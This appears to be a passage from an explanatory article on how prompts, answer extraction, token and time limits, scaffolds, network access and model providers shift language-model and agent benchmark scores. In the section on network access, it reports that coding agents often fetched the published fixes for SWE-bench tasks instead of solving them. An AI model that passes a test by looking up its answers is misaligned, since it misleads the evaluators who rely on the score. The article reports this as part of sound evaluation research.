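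Stop sequences, which end a response when a certain piece of text appears, can cause the same problem. RedSage-Bench, another of the audited benchmarks, stops at the first new line. Qwen3.6, an open-weight reasoning model, starts a new line early in its reasoning, so the harness received nothing. Removing the stop sequence, allowing enough tokens and discarding the reasoning before extracting the answer raised its score by 85.9 points.

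### Answer extraction

The score also depends on how the harness extracts the final answer from a finished response. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's responses to GSM8K and applied three extraction rules to the same text. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.4%. Taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%, because some responses did not have their final answer at the marker. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the end, gave only 54.6%, because it often missed correct answers by picking up a number from the middle of the working.

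Some answer-extraction patterns fail on a particular kind of answer. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a public implementation of MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Its extraction code treats every full stop as a decimal point and removes the zeros after it. German uses a full stop to separate thousands, so the code would convert "2.000" (two thousand) to 2. This error would account for part of the apparent gap between a model's English and German scores.

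The same regular expression can also work much better on one benchmark than on another. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted how often a regular expression found no answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it found none in 2.6% of responses to MMLU but 25.2% of those to GPQA. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 0.1% and 3.6%. A regular expression checked only on an easy benchmark may miss many answers on a harder one, and the number it misses varies between models.

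The audit by Berriche and colleagues found that a strict matching rule typically lowers a model's score only slightly, but can occasionally lower it to almost zero. Across the eight models affected, the median difference was 1.3 points between requiring a response to match the correct answer exactly and requiring it only to begin with that answer. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench under the first rule and 80.0% under the second.

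The harness also needs a rule for responses it can't read. One part of CTI-Bench, a benchmark on cyber threats, leaves them out when calculating the score. Gemma-4, a Google open-weight model, gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its official score was therefore 100%, but it would have been 0.2% if unreadable answers had counted as wrong.

### Written answers or likelihoods

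Likelihood scoring avoids extraction, but it can score a model far too low. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions by four methods. Two that used written answers gave 77.2% and 75.2%, and a conventional likelihood method gave 75.8%. The fourth put the questions into a chat template and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D at the start of the reply. It gave 21.1%, slightly worse than guessing, because the model did not reliably begin its reply with a letter. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for Mistral 7B, so no single correction would work for every model.

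The direction of the effect also varies by model. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with written answers and 86.6% with likelihoods, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with written answers and 59.2% with likelihoods. The median gap among the eight affected models was 2.8 points.

The scoring method can also make a model seem sensitive to prompt wording when its answers are stable. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, likelihood scoring gave Gemma-2 scores with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. When the model wrote its answers and a second language model marked them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, code that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave scores about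 as stable as those from a language model judge, so good extraction rules can be enough to keep scores stable.

This result casts doubt on older reports of extreme prompt sensitivity, many of which relied on likelihoods or rigid matching. Individual answers still changed with the wording. When human markers checked Gemma-2's responses to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, only 52% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 templates. The changes between right and wrong answers largely cancelled out in the total score.

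### Have reasoning models outgrown prompt sensitivity?

Epoch AI says that prompts typically have little effect on modern reasoning models' scores on simple benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond. Its own test of gpt-oss at high reasoning effort is weak evidence for this. Scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, and the differences were indistinguishable from noise, but with only 198 questions the test could have missed a real effect of a few points.

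Ku's LSAT experiment is stronger evidence because it used more questions and tested for equivalence. The three prompts were a plain question, a long system message with an expert persona and a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, scores were equivalent within 2 points in every comparison. A plausible reason is that a reasoning model can work through the problem before it replies, even with a single letter. An ordinary model that follows the letter-only instruction can't write out its reasoning first.

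These scores are so close to 100% that a better prompt could hardly have raised them, and the result may not carry over to harder tests. Ku could not establish equivalence for the two small distilled models, which scored around 60%. These models also reason at length, so a reasoning phase does not guarantee a stable score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models lost significant accuracy when prompts departed from their training format.

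In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on the worst paraphrases, but this does not test Ku's claim about full reasoning because Romanou and colleagues ran the model with minimal reasoning. They also tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on questions with typing errors, missing words or extra spaces. Reasoning made the model more accurate but reduced the loss from these changes only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

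The claim is therefore well supported for reasonable changes of wording and option order, when a strong model uses its full reasoning on a multiple-choice test that is easy for it. It does not extend to token limits or answer extraction. The failures of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 both date from 2026, and long reasoning makes a tight token limit more likely to lower the score. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning, never reached its answer, and scored 8.4%.

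The table lists the main measurements in percentage points. Some rows compare two settings and others give the spread over many, so the values are only roughly comparable between the two kinds of row.

| Setting | Size of effect | Models | Study and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of instructions | 8 | Mistral 7B | Habba and colleagues, 2025 |
| Paraphrased questions, worst case | 0.4 and 5.7 | Claude Opus 4.5; GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | Romanou and colleagues, October 2026 |
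| System message | standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.6 | 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Song and colleagues, 2026 |
| Prompt design | 5 to 9 | models on four benchmarks | *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, 2026 |
| Three prompts, full reasoning | equivalent within 2 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 | Ku, April 2026 |
| Prompt and temperature | range of 6, not significant | gpt-oss | Epoch AI, undated |
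| Order of worked examples | 34 | Qwen3-8B | Verma, August 2026 |
| Random option order | at most 0.8 | eight reasoning models | Ku, April 2026 |
| Sampling method | 40 | Primus-Merged, one of ten tested | Berriche and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Token limit, 256 or 1,024 | 42 | Qwen3-8B | Verma, August 2026 |
| Token limit, 5 or 16 | 81 | GPT-5.4 | Berriche and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Stop sequence and related fixes | 86 | Qwen3.6 | Berriche and colleagues, September 2026 |
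| Answer extraction, same text | 36 | Qwen3-8B | Verma, August 2026 |
| Answer extraction, same text | median 1.3, maximum 80 | eight affected models | Berriche and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Written answers or likelihoods | median 2.8, maximum 41 | eight affected models | Berriche and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Tools removed (a different task) | 36 | o4-mini | *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, 2026 |

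## Which settings move the scores of AI agents?

An agent's score depends on more settings than a question-and-answer score does, because the model has to act in an environment over many steps. On a programming task, the model requests a command, the scaffold runs it on an isolated computer, and the model reads the output before requesting the next one. One task can take more than a hundred of these steps. Each step takes time, uses the computer's memory, lengthens the history that the model has to reread, and needs a response from the model's provider. If the attempt runs out of time, memory or room for the history, or if the provider doesn't respond, it usually fails, even if the model could have solved the task.

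### Scaffolds

Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up an agent benchmark. The differences mentioned earlier, 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, are the largest for each model, so changing the scaffold usually moves the score by less. Public leaderboards contain gaps of similar size. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that GPT-5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 range from 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, to 49.6% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own product.

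In an ICML 2026 workshop study, Vats and Golev found much smaller differences in scores but a very large difference in cost. They ran two models in three scaffolds on the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tasks solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
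| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Each model's scores differ by at most 8 points across scaffolds, but this does not contradict Epoch AI's figures. With 50 tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. Goose and OpenCode were only 2 points apart with Qwen, but the interval for that gap includes a 12-point lead for OpenCode. The study could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one Epoch AI reports for GPT-5. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, which removes one of the usual differences between scaffolds.

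The wording of an agent's instructions can matter more than the software around it, called the scaffold. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to write tests that expose faults planted in software libraries. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% of the faults in the OpenHands scaffold and 78.6% in Claude Code, a difference that chance could explain. When the instructions only asked for a test that fails, without naming a testing method or asking the agent to cover the whole specification, the model found 39.3%, because it tended to stop after exposing one fault. The two sets of instructions arguably define different tasks, so the drop isn't purely a failure of ruggedness.

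A better way to judge a scaffold's effect is to compare it with a rerun in which nothing changes. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) makes this comparison for seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun. Switching the model changed 26%. The scaffolds' scores, averaged over the seven models, differed by no more than 1.5 points.

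The results also show that a single run can mislead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted 445 easier tasks twice in each of three scaffolds. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

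Some scaffold effects were too large to dismiss, but they did not carry over from one model to another. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the 445 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest 45 tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the easier ones. Large published gaps between scaffolds may also reflect how well an evaluator connected a scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

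Scaffolds may matter more outside programming. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning. The first scaffold was a plain loop of thinking and acting, the second split the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a complete plan before acting. At the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction and Epoch AI's view that stronger models depend less on their scaffold. Part of the 28-point difference may come from the tools, because the plain loop had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool.

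### Cost as a second response

In Vats and Golev's experiment, the choice of scaffold hardly affected scores, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. A tester who recorded only scores would miss this difference. OpenCode took only about 1.2 times as many turns, so longer attempts do not explain it.

The factor of 40 is probably too high. Based on the published averages, Goose used fewer than 800 tokens per turn. But mini-SWE-agent, the leanest scaffold in Liu and Han's study, sends about 1,400 tokens in its first request, and every later request repeats the growing history. Goose's token count may therefore omit some of the text it resends. Vats and Golev themselves list differences in how scaffolds count tokens as a possible cause of the gap.

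A run's cost also isn't proportional to its token count, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. For two of the models Liu and Han tested, repeated text cost 3% and 29% of the normal input price. They priced every run from its own token counts. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, too small a difference to separate from chance, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

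Token use and time per task are still worth recording as a second response, with a separate effect estimated for each factor. The data are already in the logs, and a change in token use can be clear when the change in score is too small to distinguish from noise. They can also give early warning of a problem with limits, because if a new scaffold doubles the tokens or time per task without changing the score, the score may well fall under a tighter limit. They should stay separate from the score, because a combined figure would hide which had changed.

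### Time limits

Time limits cause some of what looks like a scaffold effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which each task has its own time limit. More than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's scaffold, to 68% in Claude Code, although the models in each scaffold also differed.

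They then raised the time limits to as much as 32 times their original values. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. With the longest limits, most of this gap disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower. An evaluator who compared the scaffolds only under the standard limits would have thought Terminus-2 was much worse at helping the model solve the tasks.

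An agent's speed also depends on the servers running the model. When Liu and Han ran the Qwen models on their own machines, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other scaffolds because of how Claude Code reused previously processed text, so they gave it twice as much time. Under the same time limit, the slower steps would have lowered its score. A busy provider could also lower an agent's score by slowing it down.

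In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2 with and without its time and memory limits, five times in each condition. Removing the limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10%. They also found that most developers publish scores from runs with the limits, but that the published scores for the Qwen models come from runs without them. A reader comparing the two kinds of score could mistake the effect of the limits for a difference between models.

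Terminal-Bench's maintainers chose settings more systematically for version 4.0 in August 2026. They started with ample resources and then chose settings that left the scores unchanged, which led to the flat eight-hour limit described above. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, but the maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, so the new limits may not account for all of the improvement. The remaining errors were mostly refusals by the model and responses that exceeded the output limit.

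This calibration is valid only for agents like those tested. The eight-hour limit could matter more for a future model that works even longer than Sonnet 5, so the maintainers would have to repeat the check.

### Why two levels can mislead

A time limit affects an attempt only when it is shorter than the time the attempt needs. An attempt that needs 50 minutes usually fails under a 45-minute limit, but raising the limit from one hour to two does not help it. As the limit increases, the benchmark score rises as more tasks get enough time, then levels off once every solvable task does.

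Suppose an agent can solve 70 of 100 tasks if it has enough time. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Time limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 40 |
| 1 hour | 60 |
| 2 hours | 67 |
| 8 hours | 70 |
| 16 hours | 70 |

A ruggedness test that compares time limits of 8 and 16 hours would find no effect, while one that compares 15 minutes and 8 hours would find an effect of 30 points. Neither test would show that an evaluator with a tolerance of 3 points can lower the limit to about two hours. The effect also depends on the model, because an agent that works half as fast would need two hours to solve the 60 tasks that this one solves in an hour. Memory and token limits work in the same way.

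Two levels of a setting are enough to find out whether two protocols give comparable scores. *Motif 3*, a developer's technical report (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), describes a time limit for Terminal-Bench 2.1 of two hours per task, or the task's own limit if that is longer. But the official leaderboard for version 2.0 doesn't allow submitters to change the benchmark's limits. An evaluator could run the benchmark under both rules to see if the difference matters, but would need more levels to find the threshold at which it starts to matter.

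An evaluator can test several time limits without rerunning the agent for each one. The evaluator runs the agent once with a generous limit, records when each attempt finishes, and then calculates the score for any shorter limit by counting later finishes as failures. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that check other code for faults, uses this kind of analysis for seven models and three scaffolds at limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes. The calculated scores are reliable only if the agent would behave the same way under the shorter limit. An agent told it has only ten minutes might skip its final checks and finish in time.

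The score also depends on how the harness treats unfinished work. Terminal-Bench's harness grades whatever the agent has left when time runs out, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the attempts that ran out of time passed anyway. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data science agents, records a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission file. It enforces separate limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, on the grounds that producing a quick first solution and improving it over time are different abilities, which would mean that each limit measures something different.

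A longer time limit can raise an agent's score by at most the share of attempts that failed by running out of time, so one run is enough to put an upper bound on the gain. The share of cut-off answers limits the gain from a higher token limit in the same way. The real gain may be much smaller, because an agent that runs out of time may be stuck on a task it would never solve.

Sometimes a timeout has no effect because another limit applies first. The code for PBT-Bench set a time limit of 120 seconds per test under one set of instructions and 300 seconds under a second set, which might have given the second an unfair advantage. But the interface that ran the tests returned after 30 seconds in both cases, so neither limit applied and the difference existed only in the configuration file. When Jing and colleagues regraded the results from the first condition under the second's settings, only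 2 of 7,699 verdicts changed, and they attribute both to randomness in a test.

### Memory, processors and network access

An agent's program usually crashes or stops if it needs more memory than the sandbox allows. When Buchanan and colleagues audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found eight with faults in the environment, including memory, time or processor limits that were too tight. In some cases, even the reference solution reached a limit. They raised these limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the marking program needed, but a valid solution that needs twice as much memory as the reference may still fail.

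More processor cores can lower an agent's score. One task requires the agent to build a large program, and the build starts more parallel jobs when it detects more cores. On a machine with many cores, these jobs can use up the memory. Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, fixed this by limiting the number of cores visible to the task. Z.ai reports that this and other repairs to the environments, such as installing a program whose absence crashed Claude Code, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

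Evaluators also differ in how strictly they enforce the stated resources. Anthropic reported a Terminal-Bench score for Claude Opus 4.6 from machines that guaranteed each task its stated resources but let it use up to three times as much. The multiple of three in the list of candidate factors above therefore has at least one precedent.

Network access can change scores even more, because an agent may find the answer online, where the published repairs for SWE-bench tasks are often still available. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and develops its own models, examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of them, the agent had retrieved the repair instead of working it out. After Cursor restricted internet access and hid each project's later history from the agent, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the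 score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Liu and Han found the same behaviour in early runs with internet access. The DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked access to everything except the model and a source of software packages. The block would have made two of OpenCode's tools fail, because OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance.

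Open network access is a poor candidate for a ruggedness test of a coding benchmark because it changes what the benchmark measures, from repairing software to either repairing it or finding the published repair. The evaluator should decide in advance which of these to measure, then check that any network restriction doesn't disable part of a scaffold.

### Token and step budgets

Agents work under several limits at once. Each response has a token limit, the model can handle only a certain number of tokens at a time, and some evaluators also limit the number of steps. The same limit can affect scaffolds differently because they handle it differently.

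OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B seem to be an example. On the 445 tasks, Claude Code reached its response length limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its attempts ended with a cut-off response, of which 33 failed. To test this explanation, Liu and Han selected 73 tasks on which OpenCode had reached the limit and ran each twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation, but a difference this large could still be chance (p = 0.076).

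Long tasks can also fill the model's context window, which has to hold the whole history. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history when it grows too long, whereas mini-SWE-agent stops. With Qwen3.8-27B on the hardest 45 tasks, the context limit ended 11 of mini-SWE-agent's attempts in one run, compared with at most one for each of the others. The model also failed most of these tasks in the other two scaffolds, so a larger window might not have helped much. As with timeouts, far more attempts can reach the limit than lose points because of it.

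Step limits are hard to apply equally because each scaffold defines a step differently. Vats and Golev limited Goose and OpenHands-SDK to 40 turns, but OpenCode had no such setting, so only the 15-minute time limit applied to it. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's attempts would have reached a 40-turn limit. Other evaluators allow many more steps. Chung and colleagues allow 250 for SWE-bench Verified, with up to 16,000 tokens per step and four hours per task, and Liu and Han allow 300.

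The step budget can also change which of two models scores higher. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models before and after training on tasks that take several turns. The trained models' advantage shrinks as the number of allowed turns falls, and in some cases it disappears or reverses. A developer who tested only with a small budget could conclude that the training had failed.

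Epoch AI notes that some scaffolds used on Terminal-Bench also set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator cannot see or correct. Two runs with the same stated budget may then use different amounts of it for reasoning.

### Model providers

The same open-weight model can score differently depending on which company serves it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Every model's score differed between providers, though by varying amounts.

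Some causes of score differences had little to do with the model's answers. Providers refuse requests when too many arrive at once. Epoch AI counted repeated failures as wrong answers, so these refusals substantially lowered GLM-4.6's scores at several companies that offer it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers. Other companies returned empty or shortened responses even though the model had not reached the token limit, or applied a lower limit than the one requested. When gpt-oss was run on Amazon's service, the reasoning effort setting did not reach the model, as described above.

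Providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than older models such as Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators because demand for independent scores is highest just after a release, when such faults are most common.

Most of these tests used one request per question. An agent makes many requests per task, so a small failure rate can lower its score more. If one request in 1,000 fails and each failure ends the attempt, failures end 0.1% of attempts at a single question but about 10% of attempts at a task with 100 requests (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Retrying failed requests prevents most of these losses if the provider recovers quickly.

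The programming interface can change an agent's score even when no request fails. MiniMax, the developer of the M2.5 model, reported that one of its models scored 23 points higher on tau-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one introduced by OpenAI. In tau-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer over several turns. A plausible explanation is that the standard interface did not give the model its earlier reasoning at each turn. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its own newer interface. Both companies have an interest in promoting their interfaces, but an evaluator can check such a claim by running the same tasks through the two interfaces being compared.

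How to score failed requests is itself a test setting. Epoch AI counted them as wrong only when comparing providers. For its published scores, it normally repeats the failed questions until no errors remain. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the model, including infrastructure failures. Buchanan and colleagues excluded infrastructure failures, about 27% of all attempts, from their breakdown of why agents fail. At that rate, an agent that solved 60% of the remaining tasks would score only 44% if the infrastructure failures counted as wrong.

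The rule for counting failed requests can change the apparent effect of another setting. In Starace's experiment, a software fault in the connection to the provider stopped many of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts, mainly in the two structured scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong, the gap between the best and worst scaffold is 14 points at the harder level and 13 at the easier one. If they are excluded, the gap is 28 points at the harder level and 3 at the easier one. An evaluator should therefore choose the rule before the first run and report how many requests failed under each scaffold.

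## Do settings interact too strongly for a small design?

Eight- and twelve-run designs work well when each setting changes the score by about the same amount regardless of the other settings. Otherwise, aliasing can make a harmless setting look important or hide one that matters. In AI evaluations, the clearest large interactions come from settings that cut off answers or make them unreadable, and from differences between models. There is little evidence about other settings because few experiments have had enough runs to separate interactions from noise.

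### Why chemists expect small interactions

According to ASTM, the estimates from a ruggedness test are valid only if interactions and curvature are "relatively negligible". (Curvature means that an effect isn't proportional to the change in the setting.)

As mentioned earlier, the assumption is safer when the changes are small, and a little calculus shows why. Suppose the result depends smoothly on two numerical settings, x and y, and the tester moves each by h on either side of its nominal level. Then, approximately,

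effect of x = 2h × (slope of the result in x)

interaction of x and y = 2h² × (rate at which that slope changes with y).

Halving h, the size of each setting change, halves the effects but divides the interaction by four. If two settings each have an effect of 4 points and their interaction is 2 points, halving both changes reduces each effect to 2 points and the interaction to 0.5 points.

AI evaluators often can't make the changes smaller, because there is no intermediate step between one scaffold and another. A token limit can be changed by small amounts, but its effect isn't smooth. Experiments are therefore needed to learn how such settings interact.

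### An experiment with all 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five scaffold components on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. The components were blocks of text in the system prompt for planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The planning block, for example, told the model to plan its search before each action, and the reflection block told it to check its progress after each result. Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions with each of the 32 combinations. The score was F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

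At first sight, the results support small designs. A formula that adds five single effects explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores. Adding all ten pairs of components raises this only to 93.7%. Liu then left out each combination in turn and predicted its score from the other 31. The formula with only single effects explained 87% of the variance in the left-out scores, compared with 75% for the formula with pairs, which had fitted some of the noise.

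Tools alone explain 86% of the variance. The average score is 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without them. The tool block also contains the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it had no set way to answer. Few evaluators would leave that command out by accident, so the effects of the other four components when the tools are on are a better guide to a ruggedness test.

The table splits those 16 scores into two groups by whether the number of other components is even or odd. Each group is a balanced eight-run design for four factors.

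| Even number of other components | F1 | Odd number of other components | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.284 | planning | 0.204 |
| planning, memory | 0.178 | memory | 0.180 |
| planning, reasoning | 0.147 | reasoning | 0.217 |
| planning, reflection | 0.160 | reflection | 0.212 |
| memory, reasoning | 0.183 | planning, memory, reasoning | 0.210 |
| memory, reflection | 0.204 | planning, memory, reflection | 0.142 |
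| reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 |
| all four | 0.210 | memory, reasoning, reflection | 0.213 |

In the even group, the four runs with planning average (0.178 + 0.147 + 0.160 + 0.210) ÷ 4 = 0.174, and the four without it average 0.236, so the effect of planning is −0.062. In the odd group, the averages are 0.203 and 0.206, so the effect is −0.003. A tester who ran only the even group would tell people to remove the planning instructions, while one who ran only the odd group would say that they don't matter.

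| Component | Effect in all 16 runs | Even group | Odd group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | −0.032 | −0.062 | −0.003 |
| Memory | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.036 |
| Reasoning | +0.018 | −0.004 | +0.039 |
| Reflection | +0.008 | +0.013 | +0.003 |

The four single effects explain only about 37% of the variance among these 16 runs, so the 91.6% figure mostly reflects the tools. Pairwise interactions can't explain why the groups disagree, because an eight-run design for four factors keeps single effects separate from pairwise interactions. The gap for planning must come from an interaction among three or more components or from noise.

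### How much of this is noise?

Liu repeated some combinations with ten random seeds. With tools on, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.04. An effect estimated from eight runs therefore has a standard error of 0.028, and the difference between two such effects has one of 0.04. The gap for planning is 0.059, or 1.5 standard errors, and the other three gaps are smaller, so chance could easily produce all four.

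Chance could produce nearly all the variation in the first table. Its 16 scores have a standard deviation of 0.040, about what running one unchanged set-up 16 times would give. Four effects fitted to 16 random scores would explain 27% of their variance on average, not far below the 37% found here.

Using the same seed for two set-ups did not cancel the noise. Across the ten seeds, the difference between the tools-only agent and the agent with all five components had a standard deviation of about 0.065, close to the 0.063 expected from independent runs.

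The ten-seed averages are more reliable, and they show that some differences are real. Tools alone scored 0.233, while all five components scored 0.177 (p = 0.023). The averages also give some support for an interaction between reasoning and reflection. Adding structured reasoning to the tools lowered the score by 0.018 when reflection was off and raised it by 0.027 when reflection was on. The two effects differ by 0.045, or about two standard errors. In the single runs, they differed by 0.126, nearly three times as much.

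Liu emphasises such changes of sign. In the single runs, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.067 when added to tools alone, but raised it by 0.094 when added to tools, planning and reflection. The second figure depends on a score of 0.254 for the agent with everything except memory, which averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds. If the score of 0.160 without structured reasoning is accurate, using that average shrinks the gain from 0.094 to 0.010.

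A broader count is also inconclusive. Liu compared the benefit of adding a component to a small set with the benefit of adding it to a larger set that contained the small one. The benefit was greater in the larger set in 183 of 325 comparisons (56%). The confidence interval of 43% to 66% includes the 50% expected if there were only noise and no interactions.

Because the single effects fit well, Liu concludes that developers can judge each component independently. The data don't justify this for the four smaller components, nor do they show that strong interactions are common. The formula that included pairs may have predicted poorly because fitting it meant estimating 16 quantities from 32 noisy scores. Running ten seeds for each of the 16 combinations with tools would reduce the standard error of the gap between the groups from 0.04 to 0.013. Liu published ten-seed averages for eleven of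 these combinations.

### Stronger evidence of interactions

Interactions are easier to see when one setting causes failures that another can prevent. In the experiment by Buchanan and colleagues described above, longer time limits removed most of a 20-point gap between two scaffolds. If they had removed the whole gap, the interaction between scaffold and time limit would have been 10 points. An eight-run design with seven factors would have added those 10 points to the estimated effect of a third setting, or subtracted them from it. Likewise, Hua and colleagues found that the prompt template had a large effect on Gemma-2 under likelihood scoring and hardly any when a second model marked written answers.

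Evaluators can find many of these problems before they design the experiment. If the logs contain no cut-off responses, timeouts or unreadable answers at either level of a setting, that setting can't interact with another through such failures. If there are failures, fixing their cause or studying it separately is better than including it in an eight-run plan.

Published claims of interaction don't always have enough runs to support them. *Beyond the Model* (2026) added six components to a minimal scaffold, first one at a time and then all together, and measured their effect on ProgramBench, in which agents write whole programs from scratch. With Qwen3.7-Max, structured tools raised the score by 4.6 points, specialised subagents (helper agents for particular parts of the task) raised it by 5.9, and compressing the history lowered it by 4.9. All six components together raised it by 7.4. The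 paper concludes that the components are not independent, because the combined gain isn't the sum of the separate ones. But those three effects add up to 5.6 points. Planning and optional instructions each added small gains, and general-purpose subagents lowered the score, so the sum of all six may be close to 7.4. The experiment also can't show which components interact, because it didn't test intermediate combinations.

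A wide range of scores isn't evidence of interaction either. *Beyond Benchmarks*, an ICML 2026 paper, introduces a framework called LLM evaluatology that estimates single effects and interactions with a factorial design. It reports that evaluation choices alone, including question format, step-by-step reasoning and limits on answer length, can change a model's accuracy by up to 70%. A severe token limit or several additive effects could produce a change that large without any interaction.

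The framework's approach still suits this question. BenchCouncil's *LLM Evaluatology*, a leaderboard based on the framework, varies ten evaluation components jointly, on the grounds that studies of one component at a time miss interactions. Even with two levels each, ten components have 1,024 combinations, so the leaderboard tests a sample.

### Interactions between settings and models

A setting can affect models differently even if it doesn't interact with any other setting. In HEPTABench, Menzo and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, eight problems about particle decay, ten times each. With ordinary coding tools, it produced complete solutions in 6 of the 80 attempts, or 8%. With added tools for symbolic physics calculations, it did so in 63, or 79%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 80 with the ordinary tools alone.

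Menzo and colleagues did not run GPT-5.5 with the physics tools, but it scored 100% without them, so the tools could not have raised its score. The tools' effect was therefore 71 points for Haiku and at most zero for GPT-5.5, which makes the interaction at least 36 points. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two models used different scaffolds and the Haiku runs with physics tools also included an instruction to use them. The tools also do part of the calculation, so they change what the score measures. HEPTABench is therefore poor evidence about a small change in protocol, though it is still good evidence that an effect can depend on the model.

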